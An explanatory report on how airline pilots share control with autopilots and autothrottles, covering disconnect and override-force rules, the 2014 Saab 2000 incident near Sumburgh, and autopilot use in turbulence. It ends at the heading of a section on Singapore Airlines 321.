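# How pilots override flight automation in turbulence and equipment failure, and why flexible automation is hard to see through

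## How pilots and computers share the flying of an airliner

An airliner's autopilot moves the flight controls to hold or reach a target, such as an altitude, a heading or a programmed route. The autothrottle, which Airbus calls autothrust, sets engine power to hold a speed or a thrust level. Two pilots direct and watch these systems and can overrule them. On average, the pilots fly by hand for only a small part of a flight, usually the takeoff and landing, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

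The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, credits automation with a significant share of aviation's very good safety record. But Airbus' *Optimum Use of Automation* (2022), a briefing note for pilots, cites a Flight Safety Foundation count from 1998–1999 in which crews' mistakes in managing the automatic systems, and their poor awareness of what those systems were doing, were causal factors in more than 20 percent of approach-and-landing accidents. That figure is old, and it leaves out the accidents that automation prevented. Still, it suggests that a good part of the trouble lies in how pilots and automation work together, even when nothing has broken.

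### One command, from the dial to the tail

Suppose an aircraft is cruising at 33,000 feet with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged, and air traffic control clears the crew to climb to 37,000. The pilot turns a knob on the dial panel, a strip of knobs and buttons just below the windscreen, until a small window reads 37000. This sets a new target altitude, but the autopilot keeps holding 33,000 feet until the pilot also selects a mode for the climb. A mode is a state of the automation that determines its goal and how it interprets the pilot's inputs.

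To climb, a pilot can select "flight level change", a common mode for moving between altitudes. According to the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), the autothrottle then sets the engines to climb thrust, and the autopilot controls speed with the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that changes the aircraft's pitch (the angle of its nose to the horizon). With thrust fixed, lowering the nose gains speed and raising it loses speed, so the autopilot adjusts pitch to hold the target airspeed. The aircraft climbs as fast as its spare thrust allows, rather than at a chosen rate.

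Holding that pitch with the elevator alone would mean keeping it constantly deflected. Instead, the trim system tilts the whole horizontal tail slightly, until the aircraft holds its pitch with the elevator near neutral. The glossary of the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* describes the result as an airplane that flies "hands-off" at a given airspeed. When the autopilot is engaged, the aircraft trims automatically, and a pilot whose hands are off the controls cannot feel how far the trim has moved.

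Near 37,000 feet the automation changes modes with no further action from the pilot. Altitude capture, which was already armed (set to engage when its conditions were met), becomes active. The autopilot now uses the elevator to level the aircraft gradually, and the autothrottle switches from fixed climb thrust to controlling speed, which the elevator did during the climb. Once the aircraft is level, altitude hold replaces altitude capture. The aircraft has now passed through three modes, although the pilot only turned one knob and selected one mode.

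| Mode | What the elevator controls | What the engines control |
|---|---|---|
| Flight level change | Speed | Climb thrust, held fixed |
| Altitude capture | The curve onto the new altitude | Speed |
| Altitude hold | Altitude | Speed |
| Vertical speed | A chosen rate of climb or descent | Speed |

The crew can follow this sequence on the mode display, a line of abbreviations on the main flight display that shows which modes are active and which are armed. The FAA reports that some versions of altitude capture have confused pilots in service, creating a risk that the aircraft would miss its assigned altitude.

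The last row of the table shows why the choice of mode matters, although the altitude window shows 37000 in either mode. If the pilot had selected vertical speed and dialled in 2,000 feet per minute, the autopilot would have raised the nose as far as needed to climb at that rate. If the engines lack the thrust for that climb, as they may in thin air, the autothrottle reaches its limit and the speed starts to fall. The FAA asks designers to provide for this hazard.

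### Why falling speed is dangerous

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Increasing this angle gives more lift until the wing reaches a critical angle. Beyond that, the airflow separates from the upper surface, lift drops, drag rises, and the wing stalls. The FAA's *Angle of Attack Awareness* stresses that exceeding the critical angle causes a stall, and that a wing can therefore stall at any airspeed, in any attitude and at any power setting. Stalls usually happen at low speed because a slow wing needs a larger angle to carry the same weight.

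Angle of attack is easy to confuse with pitch. An aircraft with its nose 5 degrees above the horizon, climbing at 2 degrees, meets the air at an angle of roughly 3 degrees. If the nose stays at 5 degrees but the aircraft is descending at 10 degrees, it meets the air at roughly 15 degrees. The wing may then be close to stalling, even though the view out of the window has hardly changed.

Stalling speed also rises with load. In steady level flight the wings carry the aircraft's weight, a load pilots call 1 g. In a level turn at 60 degrees of bank they carry twice that, and the stalling speed rises by 40 percent, in an example from the GAJSC, a US general-aviation safety committee. Lift at a given angle of attack grows with the square of speed, so twice the lift needs √2, or about 1.4, times the speed. Pulling hard on the controls also raises the load, even without a turn.

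The range of speeds at which an airliner can fly safely narrows with height. At the extreme, which the FAA glossary calls "coffin corner", flying any faster causes high-speed buffet, a shaking of the airframe, and flying any slower causes low-speed buffet. Airliners cruise with a margin on both sides, but a pilot who takes over by hand at 37,000 feet has less room for a clumsy input than one flying near the ground.

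### Planning, following and moving the surfaces

Three layers of computing lie behind that climb, and "turning the automation off" can mean very different things depending on the layer.

The flight management system stores the planned route, with its speeds and altitude restrictions, and gives the autopilot and autothrottle their targets. Pilots program it through a keyboard, usually with their heads down. Airbus treats it as the tool for the longer term and the dial panel as the one for immediate use. It calls guidance from the stored plan "managed" and guidance from the dials "selected". A managed climb takes account of altitude restrictions along the route. Airbus's selected climb mode, "open climb", disregards them up to the altitude set on the dial, according to *Selected Vertical Modes*, documentation from the FlyByWire flight-simulator project.

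Below the planning layer, the autopilot and autothrottle follow targets in the same way, whether these come from the stored route or a pilot has just entered them.

Many modern airliners have a further layer, called fly-by-wire. The pilot's stick or control column sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The autopilot's commands also go through these computers. When the pilot switches the autopilot off, the computers still turn each input into surface movements according to set rules, called control laws. On many types they also resist a stall or an overspeed, a function called envelope protection. On older designs, cables run from the control column to hydraulic actuators, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot has much more direct control of the aircraft. Even on these designs, some automatic functions keep running, such as the damper that steadies the nose from side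 to side.

### Who is flying when the autopilot is flying

Airline crews divide the work between a pilot flying, who controls the aircraft's path, and a pilot monitoring. The FAA stresses that these roles apply whether the autopilot is on or off. It treats turning the altitude knob as flying, and says a pilot flying who needs to do something distracting should first hand control to the other pilot. The pilot monitoring compares the actual path with the intended one, calls out deviations, and steps in if the pilot flying does not correct them.

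The pilot monitoring used to be called the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, FAA guidance of 2003 favoured the present name because it describes what the person is doing. Monitoring failures continued after the change, and the committee cites Colgan Air 3407, Air France 447 and Asiana 214 as accidents that exemplify every kind.

In this report, a pilot is "in the loop" if he or she continually predicts what the aircraft should do, checks the instruments against that prediction, and can act on a mismatch in time. A pilot who looks at the instruments without making that prediction, or without being ready or able to act, is only watching. The FAA advises pilots to stay in the loop by "mentally flying" the aircraft while the autopilot or the other pilot is flying.

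### Four ways to intervene

The mildest intervention is to change a target. If the pilot turns the altitude knob back to 35,000 feet early enough in the climb, the aircraft levels off there. This works as intended only if the pilot is right about which mode is active, because the mode determines how the aircraft uses the target. Airbus lists wrong targets and wrongly engaged modes among the recurring factors in automation-related incidents.

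A pilot can also change the mode, for instance by switching from the stored route to a heading set on the dial. Airbus recommends this kind of change when a crew doubts the flight path. Reprogramming the flight management system takes time and attention, so the crew should first switch to selected guidance or fly by hand, then sort out the programming later.

A pilot can also disengage the autopilot, or switch it off, with a button on the stick or control column. The autothrottle has its own button on the thrust levers. In its chapter on loss of control, the FAA's *Airplane Flying Handbook* warns that advanced automation may mask the cause of an anomaly, and says that disengaging both systems gives the pilot direct control and possibly removes the cause. The cause may remain if the fault lies outside those systems. Airbus tells its pilots to disconnect the autopilot rather than push against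 it while it is engaged, although US certification rules require that such a push create no hazard.

As a last resort, pilots can cut off a computer or the sensor that feeds it. Disengaging the autopilot does not stop a fly-by-wire computer from acting on a false angle of attack, or a separate function from driving the trim the wrong way. The cockpit has switches that turn off some of these systems, but the pilot has to work out which unit is at fault and loses any useful functions it provided.

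These interventions require different knowledge and skills. To change a target or a mode, the pilot needs to understand the autopilot's current state. Disengaging the autopilot requires less of this understanding but more skill at flying by hand. To cut off a computer, the pilot must diagnose the problem, perhaps in a few seconds with several alarms sounding.

### Options, understanding and coping

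Flexibility here means the range of ways pilots can direct, adjust or overrule the automation. It has grown with each generation of equipment, and Airbus says that higher levels of automation give crews more options and strategies. Pilots select the features independently, so the FAA thinks the options fit badly on the ladder people sometimes picture, with full automation at the top and hand flying at the bottom. The autopilot, autothrottle and flight director (display cues that show a pilot where to steer) can each be on or off, and the targets can come from the stored route or the dials. These settings allow sixteen theoretical combinations, some of them pointless, without counting the choice of mode.

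Transparency is how easily pilots can tell what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. The US certification rule, in the eCFR's *Flight guidance system*, covers part of this. It requires the cockpit to indicate the current mode, any armed modes, and changes between modes, and it does not accept the position of a switch as the indication. A switch shows what the pilot selected, and the automation may have changed modes since. But the rule does not explicitly require the cockpit to show why a mode changed, and a crew can read a mode's abbreviation aloud without understanding it. ACT ARC makes this point about cockpit callouts, stressing that crews should understand a mode's consequences and anticipate the next mode.

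Adaptability is the ability of crew and automation together to handle a situation nobody planned for. It overlaps with flexibility, but it also requires knowledge. The FAA accepts that no training programme can cover every malfunction. It wants airlines to let crews choose whatever combination of systems suits an event that no checklist describes, but it expects those crews to know which combination to choose.

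More options do not by themselves make a crew more adaptable. A crew with an unfamiliar fault may need only one, such as disconnecting the autopilot and holding a known pitch and thrust, as long as they can see that it is the right response. Every option they are not using is another state the automation might be in, and losing track of that state can lead to an automation surprise, when the aircraft does something the crew did not expect. Pilots can override the computers to some degree on every airliner, so the harder question is when overriding helps and what pilots must be able to see for it to help.

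## How a pilot takes control back from the autopilot

A pilot normally takes over from the autopilot by pressing the disconnect button once. The autopilot releases the controls and a warning sounds. Most problems arise when a pilot instead pulls or pushes on the controls while the autopilot is still on. Some autopilots then disengage, but others stay engaged and counteract the pilot's inputs, and the pilot may not realize this is happening.

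### The disconnect button

Paragraph (a) of the US rule on autopilots, *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* (eCFR), requires each pilot to have a button that disconnects the autopilot and another that disconnects the autothrottle. The FAA's Advisory Circular 25.1329-1C describes one acceptable way to meet the rule, though a manufacturer may propose another. Under this guidance, pilots should be able to find the button without looking and press it without shifting their grip, with the other hand on the thrust levers. Designers should also consider that a pilot holding the wheel far over, or against a heavy force, may need the other hand to reach the button.

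When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a warning by both light and sound, distinct from every other cockpit warning. This applies whether a pilot or the system switched the autopilot off, because someone has to start flying at once. The sound should continue until a pilot silences it, for instance by pressing the disconnect button again. The rule requires only a caution, a lower level of alert, when the autothrottle disengages.

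The rule also limits the jolt when the autopilot disengages. This jolt, called a transient, is a disturbance in the aircraft's control or flight path that is not caused by the pilots' inputs or the weather. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a minor transient, which does not significantly reduce safety margins and is well within the pilots' ability to handle. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may cause up to a "significant" transient, which can injure people in the cabin, though not fatally. Even then, recovery must not require exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength.

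Manufacturers must also assess what happens if the button fails. The FAA accepts several backups, including the autopilot's own on-off control and the trim switch on the control wheel, but not circuit breakers. Pilots rarely need a backup, but the AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, describes a BAe ATP turboprop whose autopilot did not disengage as designed. The pilot held down the autopilot synchronisation button on the control column, felt the controls come free, and landed normally. The AAIB found no definite cause, but the autopilot's designer identified a way the servomotors, the electric motors that move the controls, could stay engaged after the autopilot had disengaged. The operator then modified its fleet so that either pilot could override either autopilot with the synchronisation button.

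### Enough force to disengage

A pilot in a hurry may move the controls against the autopilot instead of pressing the disconnect button. The FAA gives the example of a collision-avoidance alert, which calls for an immediate climb or descent and typically leads the pilot to move the controls quickly and forcefully. The FAA says the autopilot should disengage when either pilot applies a force consistent with an intention to overpower it. On some aircraft types, the FAA has found that 25 pounds at the column or wheel is enough, except during an approach. Disengaging the autopilot this way triggers the usual warning.

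The force threshold for disengaging the autopilot is a compromise. It should be high enough that a pilot who bumps the column while climbing into the seat during cruise doesn't switch the autopilot off. On some aircraft, the FAA has accepted higher thresholds for approach, landing and go-around (when the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away) to reduce nuisance disengagements. A sidestick may need a different threshold.

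A pilot can apply force to the control column without reaching the threshold that disconnects the autopilot. The pilot may rest a hand on the column without noticing, or push on it deliberately to "assist" the autopilot through a manoeuvre. These small forces can continue for a long time. Under FAA guidance, the automatic trim should not oppose the pilot during that time if the aircraft would move unacceptably once the autopilot disconnected.

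### Trim switches and control-wheel steering

In manual flight, pilots adjust the trim with a thumb switch on the control wheel. On some aircraft, moving this switch while the autopilot is engaged also disengages it, which suits a pilot who reaches for trim because the controls feel heavy. The FAA requires that this disengagement cause no more than a minor transient. It also allows designs in which the switch does nothing while the autopilot is on, although the autopilot can still adjust the trim itself.

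Control-wheel steering is an autopilot mode that takes the pilot's movement of the wheel as its input, so the pilot steers by hand while the autopilot stays engaged and gives no disengagement warning. European guidance from 1989 addressed the risk of a struggle in this mode by recommending that pilots be able to overpower the autopilot and fully deflect the control surfaces without excessive force. According to the AAIB's *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016), the European regulator and Saab both took this provision to cover only aircraft fitted with control-wheel steering. The Saab 2000, a fast twin-turboprop without this mode, therefore entered service in the 1990s with no requirement on how its autopilot should respond to a pilot's force.

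### How a pull can end in a dive

Suppose an autopilot is holding 2,000 feet and a pilot who thinks it is off pulls back on the column. The autopilot moves the column through a servo with limited strength, so a firm pull overpowers it. The elevator moves, the nose rises and the aircraft climbs, which means the override has worked so far.

But the aircraft is now above its target altitude, and the autopilot can also bring it down with the trim, which normally relieves the servo of any steady load. Because the pilot is pulling and the aircraft is too high, the autopilot trims nose-down. This makes the controls feel heavier, so the pilot pulls harder, the aircraft keeps climbing, and the autopilot continues to trim nose-down.

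The override fails when the trim can push the nose down further than the pilot can counter with the column. On most airliners, trim tilts the whole tail, so the tail and the elevator then work against each other, a position the FAA calls a "jackknife". Pulling harder no longer helps, and the pilot has to stop the autopilot or reverse the trim.

This had already contributed to a fatal accident when Saab's aircraft was new. On 26 April 1994, China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, crashed on approach to Nagoya, Japan. EASA (2006), the European aviation regulator, attributes the accident partly to conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot, which left the aircraft out of trim. The accident prompted the FAA to set up a team on the human factors of cockpit automation. The team reported in 1996, and a decade later the FAA added paragraph (l) to its rule, under which the autopilot may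 not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the flight controls.

The FAA chose the words "potential hazard" to cover dangers that might arise as well as those already present. An aircraft can fly steadily while the pilot's force on the controls balances the trim, yet be dangerous if the autopilot disengages, the pilot lets go or something else fails. The FAA also thought it unwise to prohibit overriding altogether, because it might be the crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency manoeuvre. EASA adopted a similar paragraph in 2007. The Saab 2000 had been certified in 1994, under the older rules.

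### The Saab 2000 near Sumburgh

On the evening of 15 December 2014, a Loganair Saab 2000 with 33 people on board was approaching Sumburgh, in Shetland. The commander saw a storm cell on the radar just beyond the airport, broke off the approach and turned south at 2,000 feet, with the autopilot holding that altitude. When lightning struck the aircraft's nose, the commander took the controls and began pulling back on the control column without pressing the autopilot disconnect button.

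He had some reason to believe the autopilot was already off. He had flown 4,640 hours on the older Saab 340 and only 143 on the Saab 2000, and his Saab 340 training had included a lightning strike that knocked out both generators and, with them, the autopilot. Both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnection warning as the lightning struck, but the flight recorder shows that the autopilot stayed engaged for almost three more minutes.

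During that time the aircraft climbed in steps to 4,000 feet as the pilots pulled back on the control column and the autopilot trimmed nose-down. Both pilots also used the trim switches on their control wheels. The commander believed this would disengage the autopilot, but on this aircraft type the switches did nothing while the autopilot was on. A separate pair of standby trim switches, on the console between the seats, would have disengaged it. The pilots then selected the emergency trim, which also had no effect, because the system had not detected the failure needed to activate it. By 4,000 feet they were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force and the column was almost fully back.

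The Saab 2000 has a fixed horizontal tail, so its trim moves the elevator itself, without moving the column. The AAIB gives enough detail to work out who had the greater authority. The column can move 12 degrees aft. At low speed each degree of column commands 2 degrees of elevator, so a full pull is worth 24 degrees nose-up. At high speed the ratio falls to 0.53, and the same pull is worth only 6.4 degrees. Nose-down trim can command up to 10 degrees at any speed. Leaving aside the smaller stability corrections:

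| | Full pull on the column | Full nose-down trim | Net elevator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low speed | 24° nose-up | 10° nose-down | 14° nose-up |
| Maximum operating speed | 6.4° nose-up | 10° nose-down | 3.6° nose-down |

As the aircraft gained speed, the pilots' control over the elevator shrank, but the trim's did not. A pull that easily overcomes the trim at low speed therefore can't overcome it near the aircraft's speed limit.

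At 4,000 feet the trim reached almost 9 degrees nose-down and the nose began to drop. The crew reduced power as the aircraft descended and accelerated. The autopilot disengaged as the aircraft passed 3,600 feet with its nose 10 degrees below the horizon. It disengaged because one of the air data computers, which supply speed and altitude, had sent it invalid data, probably for a very short time. Investigators found no fault in the autopilot.

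The trim switches now worked, but the trim was still almost fully nose-down. The nose reached 19 degrees below the horizon, the speed rose to 330 knots (80 above the limit), and the descent peaked at 9,500 feet per minute. At that rate, an aircraft loses 1,600 feet in about ten seconds. The aircraft began to climb again from about 1,100 feet above the sea, with full nose-up column, nose-up trim and full power, and nobody was hurt.

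The autopilot would have disengaged at 17 degrees nose-down, its built-in limit. If the data fault had not come first, that limit might still have ended the struggle, but the aircraft would have been lower, faster and pitched further down. The crew probably would not have had enough height left to recover.

### Alerts that did not get through

When a pilot overpowered the autopilot, a letter P (for pitch) or R (for roll) flashed on the main flight display. After ten seconds of continuous force, a caution message appeared, with a flashing light and a single chime. On this flight, the recorder logged the roll caution as the aircraft climbed through 2,100 feet and the pitch caution 8 to 16 seconds later. The pitch caution was on for most of the climb.

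The commander remembered none of these cautions and did not know what the P meant. The co-pilot knew that P and R stood for mistrim, but remembered seeing "PB" or "PR" and wondered whether the B referred to a system test. Saab's operations manual described the letters as signs of mistrim, but did not explain that the pilot's own force on the controls could make them appear. Pilots who already believed the lightning had damaged the elevator could easily take a mistrim as more evidence of damage.

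The AAIB thinks the commander missed the cautions because of cognitive tunnelling, a narrowing of attention under stress. It concludes that an autopilot designed to disengage at about 25 pounds of force on the controls would have done so shortly after the aircraft climbed above 2,000 feet, preventing the loss of control. Trim switches that disengaged the autopilot would also have ended the struggle early.

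Accident investigators at SHK in Sweden, where Saab designed the aircraft, disagreed with the emphasis. SHK (2016) argued that the aircraft had behaved as designed and given many warnings, and that the crew's poor understanding and handling of its systems had caused the incident. It considered better training the right answer and thought modifying a whole fleet would be disproportionate.

Training might well have prevented this incident, but every crew would have to receive it and be able to apply it in the first seconds after a lightning strike. A change to the disconnect logic has to work only when a pilot pulls on the controls or trims. That seems a strong reason to change the design, even though only about 55 Saab 2000s were still operational at the time.

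### Twenty-two airliners and five recommendations

The AAIB surveyed 22 airliner types to see how unusual the Saab's autopilot was. It looked for three characteristics together: a pilot's force moves the elevator without disengaging the autopilot, the autopilot can trim against that force, and the main trim switches neither trim the aircraft nor disengage the autopilot. Only the Saab 2000 had all three. The A300 and the Fokker 70 and 100 also had them until their manufacturers redesigned the autopilots after the Nagoya accident and several Fokker incidents.

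The AAIB made five recommendations. Its *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024) gives the regulators' responses and the AAIB's ratings of those responses, as of July 2024.

| Recommendation | Regulator's answer | AAIB's rating |
|---|---|---|
| EASA should require a safer Saab 2000 autopilot | Simple improvements might help; disengagement by force would be out of proportion | Partially adequate |
| EASA should review other large aircraft | Found no other EU design with the problem; its review also led the UK to require a change to the BAe 146 | Adequate |
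| The FAA should review other large aircraft | Knew of no other type without at least one safeguard | Adequate |
| The FAA should accept only designs that disengage under force and do not trim against the pilot | Planned to revise its circular | Partially adequate |
| EASA should do the same | Revised its guidance, but still allows an alert and a procedure instead | Not adequate |

EASA (2018) eventually ordered operators to rewire the Saab so that the main trim switches disconnect the autopilot, and the FAA issued a matching order (Federal Register, 2019). A British order in 2022 required the same kind of change to the BAe 146, a four-engined jet. None of these orders requires the autopilot to disengage when a pilot only pulls on the controls.

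The new wiring would have been enough for the crew at Sumburgh, since both pilots used the trim switches, but other crews might not use them in time. *LOC-I and Aircraft Trim Systems* (2026), by the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), describes numerous accidents and incidents in which crews never tried the trim switches, or tried them only after one or two minutes. In most of the trim-related cases it considers, the aircraft was fully out of trim in less than a minute. IFALPA represents pilots and has an interest in giving them more authority, but these delays are a serious concern for any safeguard that depends on the trim switch.

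The FAA considers any one of three safeguards sufficient: disengagement by force, disengagement by the trim switch, or a cut-out that stops the trim or disengages the autopilot when the pilot's inputs oppose it. It told the AAIB that disengagement by force may not be feasible when a manufacturer adapts an older aircraft. It also admitted that its circular warned against opposing trim on autopilots that disengage under force, but inadvertently omitted the same warning for autopilots that do not. Those autopilots arguably need the warning more. The revised circular, still dated 2014, is now active as the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

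EASA's revised guidance includes the missing warning, but lets a manufacturer reduce the hazard with an alert and a crew procedure. The alert must be noticeable enough to work and come early enough for a safe recovery. The AAIB objects that an autopilot like the Saab's could still be approved this way, although the Sumburgh incident showed that alerts and procedures cannot overcome a pilot's instinctive reactions.

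That goes slightly further than the evidence. The Saab's alerts were poor. They consisted of a flashing letter and one chime, and the manual left out the most likely explanation. The FAA doubted that they would count as appropriate under its own guidance. So Sumburgh does not prove that a better alert would also have failed. Still, a better alert would have to reach pilots when their attention is narrowest, and the other aircraft types in the survey show that manufacturers can build an autopilot that does not depend on one.

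### When the opposition suddenly disappears

An override can also go wrong when it ends. A pilot may have been pulling back on the column for a minute against an autopilot that has trimmed nose-down, with the two roughly balanced and the aircraft flying level. If the pilot relaxes, nothing counters the trim and the nose drops. If the autopilot disengages while the pilot is still pulling hard, the servo stops resisting, the column can jump back, and the nose rises. If the pilot then lets go in surprise, the nose drops because the aircraft is still trimmed nose-down.

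When the FAA wrote paragraph (l), it warned that a disconnection or a sudden release of force could cause a significant transient or loss of control if the aircraft was out of trim. The FAA later attributed improvements in the rule and its guidance to several override incidents in the 1990s, which had led the US National Transportation Safety Board to issue recommendations. Under the circular, if an autopilot does not disengage when the pilot applies force, abruptly releasing the controls must not create a hazard.

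A force threshold reduces the danger by disconnecting the autopilot before much trim has built up against the pilot's input. Some danger remains because the pilot is pushing or pulling hard when the autopilot disconnects, so the guidance also limits the transient that follows.

Pilots of aircraft without such safeguards have to avoid touching the controls while the autopilot is engaged. *Overpowering Autopilot Servos*, a section of a manual from the avionics maker Garmin, warns that even a small pressure on the pitch controls can make the autopilot's trim run, possibly to its stop. The pilot would then need more force than expected after disengaging the autopilot.

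An aircraft can also end up out of trim without any override. The FAA's *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy statement first proposed in 1999, describes ice building up on an aircraft in slow flight. The autopilot compensates, so the pilots do not feel the controls changing. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, it disengages, and the crew suddenly has to control an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and flying badly.

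The FAA's remedy is an early alert, which it calls "bark before bite". If the autopilot is holding a sustained command to counter an unusual condition, the alert should give the crew time to take hold of the controls and disengage the autopilot deliberately. Manufacturers and others objected that an autopilot should not stay engaged after a detected failure just to give a warning. The FAA agreed that if a failure requires immediate disconnection, the autopilot should still disconnect without an alert first.

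### How easily the autopilot should let go

Saab defended its design by arguing that pilots would disengage the autopilot by accident more often if the trim switches disengaged it. The company said the autopilot's main objective was "not to disconnect" but to assist a qualified crew that monitors it professionally. It also suggested that the Sumburgh incident could have ended worse with a different autopilot, because the crew was disoriented and making contradictory inputs.

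The first argument has some merit. An accidental disengagement close to the ground in cloud could be dangerous, and the higher force thresholds for approaches exist for a similar reason. The FAA also prefers an autopilot to stay engaged when the aircraft is out of trim, at least until the crew is ready to take over. These concerns justify choosing the threshold carefully or giving a warning first, but they do not explain why an autopilot should trim against a pilot who is plainly trying to fly. Saab could not document the original reasoning, and its designers had retired. Saab and the autopilot's manufacturer each attributed the decision to disable the trim switches to the other.

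The second argument is harder to test. Disoriented pilots can lose control of an aircraft when flying by hand, but at Sumburgh the trim produced much of the confusing behaviour the crew was reacting to. Investigators found that the aircraft had otherwise responded as expected to the movements of its control surfaces.

An accidental disengagement is also easier for a crew to notice than an autopilot that stays on while the pilot pulls on the controls. An accidental disengagement sets off a distinctive warning and, in normal conditions, leaves the aircraft close to trim. If the autopilot stays on, there is no disengagement warning, and the aircraft moves further out of trim the longer the pilot keeps pulling. For most of a flight, an autopilot that disengages too easily therefore seems safer than one that is too hard to override. According to the FAA, modern fly-by-wire designs disengage the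 autopilot when a pilot overrides it, and the pilot's input has no effect until the autopilot is off, so the two never move the control surfaces against each other.

Within days of the incident, without waiting for new wiring, Loganair told its Saab 2000 pilots to make sure the autopilot was off if the controls felt unusually heavy. It later had them practise the situation in the simulator. It also changed its routine so that at every disconnection the pilot flying presses the disconnect button, even if the autopilot appears to have switched itself off, and the other pilot checks the display and the switches to confirm that it is off. The disconnect button on the Sumburgh aircraft worked when investigators tested it.

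## What the autopilot and the pilot can each do in turbulence

A strong gust changes the lift on a wing faster than a pilot can react. The autopilot reacts sooner, but it cannot cancel a sharp gust either. Both can reduce the effects by keeping the wings level, the pitch steady and the speed within limits, or make them worse by correcting too much or too late. The risk is greatest in severe turbulence, which *Managing Severe Turbulence* (Charalambides, 2005), an article for Airbus operators, defines by large, abrupt changes in altitude or attitude (the aircraft's pitch and bank).

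### What a gust does to a wing

An airliner cruising at 37,000 feet and Mach 0.84, or 84 percent of the speed of sound, moves through the air at about 810 feet per second. If it enters air rising at 30 feet per second, the airflow meets the wing from slightly further below. The angle of attack grows by roughly the ratio of the two speeds:

Δα ≈ w / V

Here w is the vertical speed of the air and V is the speed of the aircraft. In this example, the answer is 0.037 radians, or about 2 degrees.

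The change in load follows from the lift equation, in which lift is ½ρV²S times a lift coefficient (ρ is the density of the air and S the area of the wing). The coefficient rises by a × Δα, where a is the wing's lift slope, the amount of extra coefficient per radian. Putting w / V in place of Δα and dividing the extra lift by the aircraft's weight W gives the formula for a sharp-edged gust, with the answer in g:

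Δn = (ρ × V × w × a) / (2 × W/S)

Round values for a large jet at that height are an air density of 0.00068 slugs per cubic foot, a lift slope of 5.5 and a wing loading (W/S) of 110 pounds per square foot. With these values, the 30-foot-per-second updraft adds about 0.4 g. A downdraft of the same strength subtracts as much, and one of about 73 feet per second would bring the load to zero, at which point anyone without a seat belt would start to float.

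The formula gives close to a worst case. It assumes that the gust arrives all at once and that the aircraft neither rises nor pitches in response. Real gusts build up over some distance, and the aircraft starts to rise with the air, which reduces the extra angle. Engineers therefore multiply the result by a factor below one. The formula also assumes that lift grows in proportion to the angle, which stops being true near the stall.

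Horizontal gusts mostly affect speed. A sudden 25-knot headwind adds only about 0.1 g, but it raises the Mach number by about 0.04, enough to push some cruising airliners past their speed limit.

### Chasing altitude and speed

When an updraft carries an aircraft above its target altitude, an autopilot in altitude hold lowers the nose. This works well in a broad, steady updraft, where the aircraft stays roughly level by descending through the rising air. The aircraft tends to gain speed, so the autothrottle reduces thrust. When the updraft ends, the nose and thrust are both low, and the engines need time to respond.

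Corrections are harder to time in choppy air. A gust changes the load at once, the vertical speed a moment later, and the altitude last. A pilot who reacts to the altimeter may push the nose down just as the rising air gives way to sinking air, which deepens the drop. If the pilot then pulls up hard, the pull adds to the load from the next upward gust.

Wingrove and Bach (1994), in *Severe Turbulence and Maneuvering from Airline Flight Records*, used elevator movements and pitch changes to separate the loads caused by manoeuvring from those caused by the air. They found large manoeuvring loads in more than half of the reported clear-air turbulence incidents. Their method measures control movements, which either a pilot or an autopilot can make. In the long, regular waves of air downwind of mountains, they found that small, well-timed pitch changes were enough to hold altitude. In strong waves,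 however, the engines had too little thrust and responded too slowly to hold speed as the wind changed.

For light aircraft, AVweb's *Turbulence Targets* advises pilots to hold a constant attitude and let the altitude vary. It warns against the urge to cut power whenever the aircraft rises and add power whenever it sinks.

### Why crews leave the autopilot on

Airbus recommends keeping the autopilot connected in severe turbulence and resisting the instinct to take over. *Serious incident on 22 July 2011 in cruise at FL350* (2012), a report by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, includes this recommendation and the checklist Air France based on Airbus' own. The crew first switches on the seat-belt signs and warns the cabin crew. In airspace where traffic cruises only 1,000 feet apart vertically, the crew also warns air traffic control, since the aircraft may not hold its altitude.

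The pilots then check that the autopilot is engaged and select a speed no higher than the one recommended for their weight and altitude. Finally, they disconnect the autothrust and set a recommended thrust by hand. A fixed setting keeps the thrust from rising and falling with each gust, but the crew must watch the speed more closely.

Slowing to turbulence speed does little to soften the jolts. For the Boeing 777, that speed is Mach 0.82, according to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *B777-300ER, 9V-SWM Turbulence Event over Myanmar* (2026), a Singaporean accident report. In the gust formula, the load from a given gust is proportional to speed, so slowing from Mach 0.84 to 0.82 reduces it by just over 2 percent. The stated purpose of the limit is to keep the aircraft within its structural design limits, and at cruising height much of the benefit probably comes from the extra margin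 below the maximum speed of Mach 0.89. Slowing much further would bring the aircraft closer to a stall.

The advice in turbulence is to hold attitude and let the altitude vary, but an autopilot in altitude hold does not quite do this. Some older autopilots could. A contributor to the pilots' forum thread *The reason why you want to keep the AP on* recalls that the BAe 146 had a turbulence mode that held a pitch attitude while the aircraft rose and fell with the air. Large altitude excursions are harder to accept now that traffic is stacked at 1,000-foot intervals.

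The main argument for leaving a modern autopilot on is how pilots tend to fly without it. BEA cites analyses of numerous severe-turbulence events indicating that crews can limit the consequences by using the automation appropriately. But this depends on the autopilot. *Manual and automatic flight control during severe turbulence penetration*, a simulator study with airline pilots, listed deficient autopilots, deficient displays and excessive pilot workload among the major factors in jet upsets. AVweb notes that many light-aircraft autopilots carry a placard forbidding their use in severe turbulence.

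A pilot has good reason to take over if the autopilot has disengaged or is clearly taking the aircraft towards a stall, an overspeed or a steep bank. A frightening jolt alone doesn't justify taking over, because it is often over before the pilot can reach the controls.

### Singapore Airlines 321, second by second

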